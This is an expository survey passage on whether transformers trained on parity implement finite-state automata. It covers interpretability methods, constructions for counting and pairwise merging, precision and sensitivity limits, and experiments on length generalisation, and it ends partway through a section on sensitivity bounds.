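# Finite-state automata in transformers trained on parity: what the networks learn and how it is recovered

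## Parity, automata and what it means for a network to implement one

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. A machine with two states can compute it by reading the bits from left to right, switching state at every 1 and staying put at every 0. Transformers, the neural networks on which current language models run, do not obviously work like that machine, because they process a whole string at once through a fixed number of layers. Parity has therefore become a small test case for whether a network that gives right answers has learned an algorithm, and if so, which one. Researchers know the smallest correct algorithm in advance, so they can compare it with what they find inside a trained network. Some networks implement something close to the two-state machine, while others use a different method that gives the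 same answers on short strings but fails on longer ones.

On the string 1011 the machine starts in the state "even" and runs as follows.

| Symbol read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | even | odd | odd | even | odd |

The automaton ends in the state "odd", so the parity is 1. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, so a method that ignores even one bit does no better than chance on random strings.

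### Automata and running products

A finite-state automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a start state q₀ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. For parity, δ(even, 1) = odd, δ(odd, 1) = even, and δ(q, 0) = q for both states. Applying δ one symbol at a time gives the extended function δ̂, which takes a state and a string and returns the final state. For example, δ̂(even, 1011) = δ̂(odd, 011) = δ̂(odd, 11) = δ̂(even, 1) = odd.

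A textbook finite automaton labels each state as accepting or rejecting, while a Moore machine can give each state any kind of output label. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that training tasks that look different often amount to different labellings of the same states. A network might have to name the current state, judge whether the string so far belongs to a language, or list the symbols that could legally come next. For parity the first two tasks coincide, because the two states carry different labels. In the third task, 0 and 1 are always legal, since any string can be extended to one with an odd number of ones, so only the end-of-string marker separates "odd" from "even". In bigger machines several states can share a label, and then the output alone is not enough to identify the state.

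Parity can also be described algebraically, and work on larger problems relies on this description. State tracking means predicting the current state after a sequence of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats the updates as elements of a monoid, a set with an associative way of combining two elements and a neutral element that changes nothing. The task is then to compute the product of a sequence of elements. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Parity is the running product in Z₂, the smallest group with more than one element, which consists of 0 and 1 under addition modulo 2. For 1011 the running sums are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the same sequence as in the table above with "odd" written as 1.

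That algebra also places parity on a scale of difficulty. In an aperiodic monoid, repeating any update eventually has no further effect, meaning that for every x there is an n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. For example, setting a variable to 4 twice is the same as setting it once. Repeatedly adding 1 modulo 2 alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so parity is not aperiodic and belongs to the next class up, the soluble monoids. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares that class to program statements such as x = x + 5, where the new value depends on the old. Updates that permute several objects are harder still, and the standard example is the permutations of five objects.

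All of this concerns full parity, where every bit counts. In sparse parity, only a fixed subset of k positions counts, and the learner is not told which ones. If the relevant positions in 1011 are the first and the third, the sparse parity is 0, although the full parity is 1. Once the subset is known, the computation is easy, and an automaton that also tracks its position in the string needs at most 2n + 1 states for n bits. The hard part is finding the subset. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 candidates, and a guess that misses even one of the three does no better than chance. Full parity requires no such search. It is hard because each answer must combine so many bits, so applying results about one task to the other requires an argument.

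### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens, here one per bit, and turns each into a vector. It also receives each token's position, because most of its components would otherwise have no information about the order of the bits. Each position then has its own residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers communicate by reading from this stream and adding to it.

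Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head assigns weights to the positions it can attend to, takes a weighted average of information from their residual streams, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream at i. In a causal transformer, the kind used for generating text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, so it is the natural place to look for an answer that depends on the whole input.

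The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) writes its output as a sum over neurons, MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(x·kⱼ) vⱼ. Neuron j takes the dot product of the residual vector x and its input vector kⱼ, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies its output vector vⱼ by the result. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the residual vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible output token. For parity, the answer is whichever of the tokens 0 and 1 has the higher logit.

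A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from one position to the next, updating it with the same function at every step: hₜ = update(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, observe that such a network, once its weights are fixed, is an automaton with infinitely many states. A transformer has no state vector that passes between positions in this way. A layer at position t can read from position t − 1 only the output of the layer below, so the lower layers at t cannot use anything the top layer computed at t − 1. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, conclude that if each state is computed from the one before, each must be computed in a deeper layer than the last, so a long enough string needs more layers than the network has. A single pass can avoid this problem by counting the ones or by merging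 adjacent blocks in pairs, but then it does not step through the states.

### When a network implements an automaton

For a recurrent network the criterion is short. There must be a map p from the network's internal states to the automaton's states such that p(h₀) = q₀ and

p(update(h, x)) = δ(p(h), x)

for every symbol x and every internal state h that the network can reach. Letting the network take a step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and letting the automaton take the step. If the equation holds everywhere, induction does the rest, and the network is in the right state after a string of any length.

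A simple example is a "network" whose internal state is one number, starting at 1. Reading a 1 multiplies the number by −1, and reading a 0 leaves it alone. Here p maps positive numbers to "even" and negative numbers to "odd". On 1011 the number goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and p maps these to the states in the table. A trained network will have many vectors for each state, which the criterion allows as long as they behave alike on all later input. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use a stricter rule to extract automata from recurrent networks trained on parity. They count two input strings as having reached the same state when the network assigns them the same hidden vector, since no later input can then separate them.

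Suppose a network counts ones. Let h be the number of ones so far, and let p take its remainder modulo 2. The equation holds, so an exact counter with unlimited range implements the parity automaton, though it makes many distinctions that parity does not need. Trained networks are not exact counters with unlimited range. They learn to map counts to parity from the counts that occur in training, and the mapping is not guaranteed to be right for larger ones. The equation must hold for every internal state that the network can reach, and a check on short strings covers only some of them.

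The definition also depends on which functions p may be. If p may be any function, it can do the computing that the network fails to do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on randomly initialised language models, which cannot do anything useful, and reached a perfect match with an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Most researchers therefore restrict p to linear maps. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which has known exceptions.

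In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a further safeguard. The network must match the algorithm in normal running, and forcing one of its internal variables to some value must also have the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm. Their running example is a circuit that computes the parity of four bits. One gate checks whether the first two bits are equal, another checks the last two, and a final gate checks whether those two results are equal. The output is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. On 1011 the first two gates give 0 and 1, so the output is 0, and forcing the first gate to 1 changes the output to 1. The circuit always agrees with the two-state automaton about the parity of four bits, but its gate for the last two bits corresponds to no state that the automaton passes through, because the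 automaton only ever holds the parity of everything read so far. Input and output data on four-bit strings therefore cannot distinguish the two methods, but an intervention on that gate can.

### Three places for the state

To apply the criterion to a transformer, one has to say what plays the part of h.

The easiest case is a model with a chain of thought, which outputs the current state as a token after each step and can read it back before the next. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the model sees the whole input followed by the states written so far, and must produce the next state. Here h is the last written token, the update is one full run through the layers, and p just reads the token. Depth is no longer a limit because each state re-enters the network at the first layer.

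Alternatively, the state is an activation vector at some layer and position that later computation uses and updates. Recurrent networks work this way by design. A transformer could do this by using one layer per symbol, as Liu and colleagues remark, but real transformers have far fewer layers than their inputs have tokens.

Alternatively, a network may compute the final state from the whole input without ever holding the earlier states. Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer answering in one pass is best understood this way, as imitating the extended function δ̂, whereas a recurrent network imitates δ. The criterion then requires only that p, applied to the final activations for a string, give δ̂(q₀, string). *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* defines "implement" similarly, requiring part of the final layer's vector at token i to encode the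 product of the first i elements. This requirement is much weaker, since any network that answers correctly at every position meets it if p may be the network's own output layer, regardless of how the network computes its answers. Saying that such a network "contains" the automaton therefore describes its behaviour and leaves its mechanism an open question.

### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

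Researchers mostly use three tools to test whether a network implements an automaton. One is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a quantity from the network's activations. For parity, one would collect the residual vectors at some layer for many strings, label each vector with the parity of the bits so far, fit the classifier and test it on new strings.

The logit lens needs no training. *MicroLens* (2026) defines it as applying the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to a residual vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a set of logits at each depth, which shows, for instance, the layer at which the logit for token 1 overtakes the logit for token 0. The lens does not reveal information in a form that the output layer cannot read.

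Both tools only observe the network. High probe accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. It may, for example, be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with synthetic tasks and found that probes could recover, with high accuracy, properties that the task did not require. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the problem to the probe and the network being separate models, so the probe's success implies little about how the network works. Parity makes this worse, because a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the parity itself from the raw bits. A linear probe cannot do that, but if the network stores the count of ones with a separate direction for each value, the probe can add up the directions for odd counts and output a parity "state"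 that the network does not represent as such.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation by changing it and observing the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar input with a different answer, overwriting one activation with the saved value. For example, 1011 and 0011 differ in one bit and have opposite parity, so if a patch between them flips the answer, the patched activation affects the answer. Copying from the run with the desired behaviour into the other run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, and either result holds only for the kind of inputs used.

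The choice of inputs matters a good deal when patching a parity network. Suppose a network computes the parity of each half of the string and then combines the two results. The strings 1011 and 0010 are both odd, but the halves of 1011 have parities 1 and 0, while those of 0010 have parities 0 and 1. Patching only the first half's result from 0010 into the run on 1011 makes the network output "even", which is wrong for both strings. Patching both results leaves the output unchanged, even though the network uses both.

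Patching whole activations is fairly safe, but searching for a direction to patch is less so, even when the search allows only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but whose output connects to nothing. A direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural will pass an intervention test. Swapping the value along that direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes the verb's number, as if the model made verbs agree with gender. They found such spurious features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

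## How a single pass can compute parity

A transformer that answers in one pass cannot step through a long string, but it can, for example, count the ones and check whether the total is odd. It can also use pairwise merging, which computes the parity of short blocks and combines neighbouring blocks until one block covers the whole string. Counting needs only a fixed number of layers, but the network must distinguish numbers that get closer together as the string gets longer. Merging avoids this problem because each block's parity is a single bit, but it needs more layers for longer strings.

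### Counting the ones

An attention head computes a weighted average, so it cannot add up the ones directly. If it weights every position equally, it gets the fraction k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length of the string. Changing one bit flips the parity but changes this fraction by only 1/n, which is 0.1 for 10 bits and 0.001 for 1000 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so a network that stores its activations in that format rounds both 500/1000 and 501/1000 to 0.5.

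For strings of one fixed length, an MLP can turn k, the count of 1s, into the parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe a 1986 network by Rumelhart and colleagues with one hidden neuron for each possible count. Neuron j outputs 1 if k ≥ j and 0 otherwise, and the output layer adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With k = 3 the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with k = 4 it is 0. Liu and colleagues build a similar one-layer transformer, where attention sums the bits and the MLP reduces the sum modulo 2. Unless its neurons apply a periodic function such as the sine, their MLP needs more neurons for longer strings because it must encode the answer for each count separately.

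Chiang and Cholak avoid the growing MLP with a two-layer transformer whose weights are the same for every input length. They add a start token at position 0, where the network produces its answer, and n now includes that token. Each position i carries the number i/n and a sign that marks i as even or odd. The computation has three steps.

1. In the first layer, a head attends uniformly and writes k/n and 1/n to every position. The 1/n is the average of a marker that only the start token carries.
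2. The first MLP compares k/n with i/n at each position. It computes (1/n)·[r(k − i − 1) − 2r(k − i) + r(k − i + 1)], where r(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The result is 1/n at position i = k and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, the start token reads this mark through two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other favouring even ones. The network subtracts the second reading from the first, so the score is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

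For the input 1011, n is 5 and k is 3, so the first step gives 3/5 and 1/5. The MLP marks position 3, regardless of which bit is there. The head that favours odd positions then gives the mark more weight, so the answer is "odd". In effect, the network treats the count as a position and checks whether that position is odd.

When n is even, the final score is

s = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2 tanh(c)/n²,

where the constant c sets how strongly each head favours its positions. Since tanh(c) is below 1, the score is smaller than 0.02 for n = 10 and smaller than 0.000002 for n = 1000. Its sign is always right, and an implementation by Chiang and Cholak made no errors on strings of up to 1000 bits. However, the probability that the network gives to the right answer is at most about 0.505 for n = 10 and 0.5000005 for n = 1000.

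The weights must also be accurate. If the weight that carries k/n is 0.1 per cent too large, a string with 500 ones produces a count of 500.5, halfway between an even number and an odd one. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight around its correct value, the loss oscillated so quickly that gradient descent would have trouble finding the solution even if it started nearby.

### Hard attention, soft attention and confidence

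Other transformers also produce such tiny scores. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied transformers with soft attention, the usual kind, in which a softmax spreads the weight over all positions. Changing one input bit in such a transformer changes the final activations by at most a constant divided by n. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, but if the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the activations, the network must give both strings almost the same probabilities. The cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction loss, therefore approaches 1 bit per string as n grows, the same as for random guessing.

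This result limits the network's confidence but doesn't settle whether its accuracy is limited, because an answer read from the sign of the score can still be correct when the score is as small as 0.000002. Hahn explains that proving as strong a limit on accuracy for soft attention as for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

A hard attention head puts all its weight on the one position with the highest score, so it does not get the count that an average over all positions contains. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026), Hahn proved that no transformer with such heads and a constant number of layers computes parity. Hao and colleagues later placed these transformers in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is the standard example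 of a problem outside AC⁰. The impossibility proof does not cover hard attention that splits the weight equally among tied positions, because such a head can still take an average.

Layer normalisation can increase the network's confidence. It subtracts the mean from an activation vector and divides the result by √(variance + ε). If ε is 0, a vector with entries s, −s and otherwise zeros is scaled to the same size however small s is. Chiang and Cholak could therefore bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as they liked. Hahn's limit does not apply in this case, because the division magnifies small differences without bound. Implementations set ε to a small positive number for numerical stability, and then the limit applies again. With ε = 0.00001, normalisation raises a score of 0.000002 only to about 0.0006. In Chiang and Cholak's tests with a positive ε, layer normalisation lowered the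 loss, but the loss still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer. A soft-attention network with exact arithmetic can express parity without layer normalisation, but normalisation affects how confident the answer can be.

### How many layers counting needs

A single layer cannot compute parity if the network's size and weights must stay the same for all input lengths. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this using average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all strings of length n. Every flip changes the parity of a string, so parity has average sensitivity n.

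In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Each head's output there is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the bits, because every bit contributes one term to each sum. The MLP and output layer amount to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of such inequalities to roughly √n, up to powers of log n, which is too little for parity. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity reaches only √n because flipping a bit matters only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced.

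Earlier proof methods could not settle the question. One of them splits the input between two parties and measures how much they must communicate, but for parity, one party only needs to send a single bit, the parity of its share. The new theorem is compatible with the one-layer transformer of Liu and colleagues because their MLP grows with the length of the string.

The minimum is therefore two layers, which Chiang and Cholak's construction achieves. But its positional encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the string, which is unavailable at most positions in a causal transformer. In 2025, Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed that dependence with a three-layer construction, and Yang and colleagues published a two-layer construction for causal transformers. Both have drawbacks that the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids.

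| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | i/n and an even/odd sign | encoding depends on string length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | soft | independent of length | does not work with causal masking; no bound on the size of the encoding |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard, with ties averaged | start token only | needs layer normalisation with ε = 0 |
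| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | soft | independent of length, polynomial size | assumes exact real arithmetic |

The four-layer construction also uses the count as an address. The last position must attend almost entirely to position k and read +1 there if k is even and −1 if it is odd. The difficulty is to separate position k from its neighbours with a softmax. One head gives each 1 in the string a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of α/n, where α is a small constant, and from this the network obtains

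γ = 10/(1 + α(1/k − 1/n)),

a number between 5 and 10 that encodes k. In the next layer, a head gives position i the weight i^γ and averages the values i¹⁰. The result again encodes k, but is larger by a factor of roughly n¹⁰. With a number that large, the attention scores in the following layer can peak at position k and exceed all others by an amount of order n⁶, so the softmax puts practically all its weight there.

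These three layers work only if k is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of n. The remaining layer handles other strings by splitting the input into a fixed, even number of interleaved strings, each with few ones. It adds a 1 to each string so that every string has at least one. Because the number of strings is even, the added ones don't change the overall parity. The last MLP then combines the parities of the separate strings. For n = 1000, the values i¹⁰ go up to 10³⁰, and the attention scores depend on small relative differences between numbers of about that size. It is an open question whether two or three layers would be enough under the same assumptions.

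### Merging adjacent blocks

Pairwise merging does without large numbers. Let P(i, l) be the parity, after layer l, of the block of 2ˡ bits that ends at position i. At the start, P(i, 0) is simply the bit at position i. Each layer then computes

P(i, l) = P(i − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) XOR P(i, l − 1),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Positions before the start of the string count as 0. The following table shows the computation for the string 10110110.

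| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, l = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 (blocks of 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 (blocks of 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 (blocks of 8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At position 8, the first layer combines bits 7 and 8 and gets 1. The second layer combines that 1 with the 1 for bits 5 and 6 and gets 0. The third layer combines that 0 with the 1 for bits 1 to 4 and gets 1, the parity of the whole string. The last row contains the parity of every prefix, which is the sequence of states the two-state automaton passes through. Most entries in the rows above it are parities of blocks that start after the first bit, which the automaton never computes.

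One head in each layer l can fetch the earlier value by attending to the position 2ˡ⁻¹ places back, and the MLP can compute the XOR of bits a and b as r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), with r as before. The number of bits covered doubles with each layer, so 1000 bits need 10 layers and a million bits need 20. Strictly hard attention is enough because each head reads from a single position. The impossibility result for hard attention therefore depends on keeping the number of layers constant as the input grows.

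Merging also works when numbers are rounded. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct a transformer that recognises any given regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) up to a chosen maximum length. The transformer merges blocks in a binary tree, with one head per layer, and every entry of its residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. Its depth grows with the logarithm of the maximum length, and so does its width, because it writes positions in binary. They then replace hard attention with a softmax and calculate that bfloat16 precision is enough for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

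### Shortcuts to other automata

Liu and colleagues extend both methods from parity to finite automata in general. They consider networks that output the state after every symbol of a string of length T. A family of such networks, one for each T, is a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than T. Some shortcuts are of little interest because they need huge tables. With √T layers, each layer could process √T symbols by looking up the result in a table, but each table would have 2¹⁰ = 1024 entries for 100 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ for 10,000 bits. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

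Every finite automaton has such a shortcut, with a number of layers proportional to log T. Each input symbol defines a function from the current state to the next one. For parity, this function either swaps the two states or leaves them unchanged. The network can compose the functions of adjacent symbols, then those of adjacent pairs, and so on, and then apply the result to the start state. For an automaton with |Q| states, this requires activation vectors of size proportional to |Q| and MLPs of width proportional to |Q|². The same construction also computes running products of permutations.

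For many automata, the number of layers need not grow with T. Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks an automaton into simple parts, much as a whole number factorises into primes. For solvable automata, the parts are counters modulo some number and memory cells that the input can overwrite. Parity is itself one of these counters. A single transformer layer can simulate any one part, and the parts feed into one another in a fixed order. The total depth is at most of order |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. The width, however, can grow exponentially or faster with |Q|, and the counters again need MLPs that grow with T unless the neurons are periodic.

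Automata that involve all permutations of five objects are not solvable. The order of their updates matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough, whereas parity depends only on the number of ones. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant-depth transformer of polynomial width, with precision logarithmic in T, can simulate a non-solvable automaton on long strings unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ contains what constant-depth circuits can compute with gates that count their inputs, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient for regular languages in general. They point out that such a proof shows which networks exist, but that training may not find them.

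### Fixed precision and automata that never go back

All the constant-depth constructions for parity rely on numbers whose precision increases with the length of the string. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers whose activations can take only finitely many values. These transformers have a constant number of layers, soft attention and no positional encodings, and each position attends only to earlier ones. The paper proves that they recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered automata, in which a run never returns to a state it has left.

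An automaton that checks for at least two ones satisfies this condition because it moves from "none so far" to "one so far" to "two or more" and never returns to an earlier state. The parity automaton violates it on the string 11, which takes it from "even" to "odd" and back to "even". The condition also excludes some automata that do not count modulo any number. For example, an automaton that recognises repetitions of ab must return to earlier states, because it alternates between a state where the next letter should be a and one where it should be b.

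The restriction comes from rounding. The weights of an attention head add up to 1, and any weight below the smallest positive number in the format becomes 0. A head can therefore give non-zero weight to only a limited number of positions, and it can count only up to a fixed threshold. Li and Cotterell show that the whole network is equivalent to a logical formula that can refer to other positions only through the phrase "at some earlier position, it was true that …", nested to at most some fixed depth K. They prove that no such formula can distinguish u(st)ᴷv from u(st)ᴷsv, for any strings u, s, t and v. If s is a single 1 and the others are empty, these are strings of K ones and K + 1 ones. The formula gives the same result for both, although one has an even number of ones and the other an odd number.

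Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, offer an intuition for the ordering. As a causal transformer reads a string, it stores vectors for each token in a cache that later positions attend to. New tokens add to the cache but never remove anything from it, so at fixed precision the network cannot return to an earlier internal state.

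Positional encodings do not make parity computable. They let the formula also refer to facts about positions, such as whether a position is even, but constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can still evaluate it. No polynomial-size family of such circuits computes parity. Letting the depth grow does help, as Brösamle and Eckstein's construction shows.

The theorem applies to strings of unlimited length, and its threshold is far beyond the lengths used in practice. With 32-bit numbers, a head can spread its weight over more than 10³⁷ positions before the weights vanish. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on parity and found accuracy close to chance on strings of 41 to 500 bits. The theorem predicts this failure, but its mechanism cannot be the cause, because no weights vanish at these lengths. The counting solution loses the precision it needs at much shorter lengths than the theorem's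 threshold, once the format can no longer distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n. In bfloat16, that happens at around 250 bits.

Changing the architecture can also make parity expressible. In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) adds a recurrence hₜ = M(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ to the transformer, where the current symbol xₜ selects the matrix M. With M(1) = −1 and M(0) = 1, this is the one-number network that flips its sign at every 1, so the state can return to its earlier value. The states can be computed in parallel during training. Because matrix multiplication is associative, a computer can multiply the matrices of adjacent blocks in pairs and obtain every state in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the length.

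## What transformers learn when they must answer parity directly

Constructions by Chiang and Cholak and by Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that small transformers can compute parity, so a network's failure to learn the task is not due to a lack of expressive power. Small transformers did poorly in early experiments. Larger ones later learned parity almost perfectly at the lengths used in training, but without written steps none of them stayed reliable on much longer strings.

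### Early failures and later successes

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on 27 formal languages and compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Their parity language contained all strings with an even number of ones. The networks received 10,000 strings of 1 to 50 symbols from this language and, after each symbol, had to list the symbols that could legally come next. A test string counted as correct only if the list was right after every symbol.

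By this measure, the transformers got 68.7 per cent of the parity strings right at the training lengths and none at lengths from 51 to 100. The LSTMs made no errors in either range. But the measure is strict. A network that makes random errors on 1 per cent of symbols would get only about 60 per cent of 50-bit strings entirely right, and one that makes errors on 10 per cent would get almost no 75-bit strings right. The score of zero means that the transformers made at least one error in every long string, but they may still have done much better than guessing on individual symbols.

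These networks had at most four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 32 entries. Liu and colleagues used eight heads, vectors of 512 entries and up to 16 layers. Their networks had to output the state after every symbol of random 100-bit strings. They could not have memorised the answers, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings and training covered a few million at most. The table gives the percentage of states that the networks predicted correctly on new strings of the same length.

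| Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 80.9 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 84.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.3 |

Two-layer networks could reach nearly perfect accuracy, but most runs did not. The percentages are averages over all positions, including the early ones, which are easy. A network that answered correctly at the first 60 positions and guessed at the other 40 would score 80 per cent, so a network with the median score of 83 may still fail completely on full-length strings. Training was also unstable, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell again.

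Training the network with the correct state at every position helps it a lot, since each string also supplies the answers for all its prefixes. Liu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by hiding the correct state at random positions during training. The transformers still learned parity at every hiding rate tested, but did much worse on permutations of five objects when few labels remained.

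### Signs of counting

To find out what such networks had learned, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length in which the probability of a 1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. About 99 per cent of the training strings contained between 12 and 28 ones. The transformers became less accurate as the probability moved away from 0.5, and their accuracy also fell as the number of ones in a test string moved away from 20. An LSTM was perfectly accurate at every probability.

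A network that used the two-state automaton would handle a string with 35 ones as well as a string with 20, because both need the same two transitions. Pairwise merging should also work, because each merge combines two bits and all four combinations are common in training. But a network that adds up the ones and has learned the parity of each total separately would fail as these transformers did, because totals such as 35 almost never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the transformers count the ones.

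The transformers did worse on low counts of 1s than on high counts, even though every training string has low counts near its start. Liu and colleagues think the networks had tied the count to the position. A count of 5 is typical at position 10 but very rare at position 40. A head that attends evenly also outputs 5/10 in the first case and 5/40 in the second, and an MLP that handles the first value may not handle the second. Adding a random shift to the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which fits their explanation.

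All of this evidence comes from the networks' answers. Liu and colleagues did not locate a count inside a parity network. They found heads that spread attention evenly in a network trained on a different task, tracking a position on a line with a wall at each end, but they do not claim that trained networks generally match their constructions. A parity network could also count the ones within short blocks and then merge the blocks' parities, and it too would do badly on inputs with an unusual proportion of ones.

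After training on 40 bits, the transformers also lost accuracy quickly on longer strings, in tests of up to 128 bits. This was partly because the longer strings used position numbers that had never occurred in training. Randomly shifting the positions by up to 400 helped, and so did removing the positional encodings, but neither made the networks perfect. A network that counts ones would have a further problem, because a random 128-bit string contains about 64 ones and no training string could contain more than 40.

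Removing the positional encodings helped, even though Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a causal transformer without them cannot recognise parity. On a string of ones, every head averages identical vectors, so the network gives the same output at every position. But this forces errors only in the unbroken run of ones at the start of a string, which is usually short. After the first 0, the averages differ from position to position. The proof also assumes that there is no start token, which would make the averages differ even on a string of ones.

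### Adding written steps

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with a scratchpad, a form of chain of thought in which the correct state follows each bit in the input. At test time, the network fills in the states with its own predictions. Each prediction requires computing one transition of the automaton from the last written state and the new bit.

The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. The network can still attend to the earlier bits, so it may compute each answer from the whole input instead of from the written states. When Liu and colleagues also biased the attention heads towards recent tokens, the transformers had perfect accuracy on the longer strings and for every proportion of ones. The researchers would not expect the bias to help without the scratchpad, because a direct answer depends equally on every bit, however distant. The combination is slower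 than answering in a single pass, because the network must run once for every bit.

### Why such solutions are hard to find

Chiang and Cholak noticed that a tiny change to one weight ruined their hand-built parity network. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that this problem is unavoidable on long strings for transformers with a fixed number of layers, if the activation vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers, which is easily true of ordinary transformers.

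Their argument begins with the small differences that averaging leaves between strings that differ in one bit. The network has to amplify them, either with large weights or with layer normalisation, which amplifies most when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. Let B(x) measure the total amplification by normalisation on the string x, multiplied over all layers, and let C be a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. Hahn and Rofin show that

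C · E[B(x)²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where E is the average over all strings of length n, as(f) is the average sensitivity of the function f, and H is the number of heads. For parity, as(f) is n, so the right-hand side grows roughly like √(n/log n), and either the weights or the amplification must grow with it. Majority has an average sensitivity of about √n, and the right-hand side stays small. The same goes for a function that returns the first bit, with an average sensitivity of 1.

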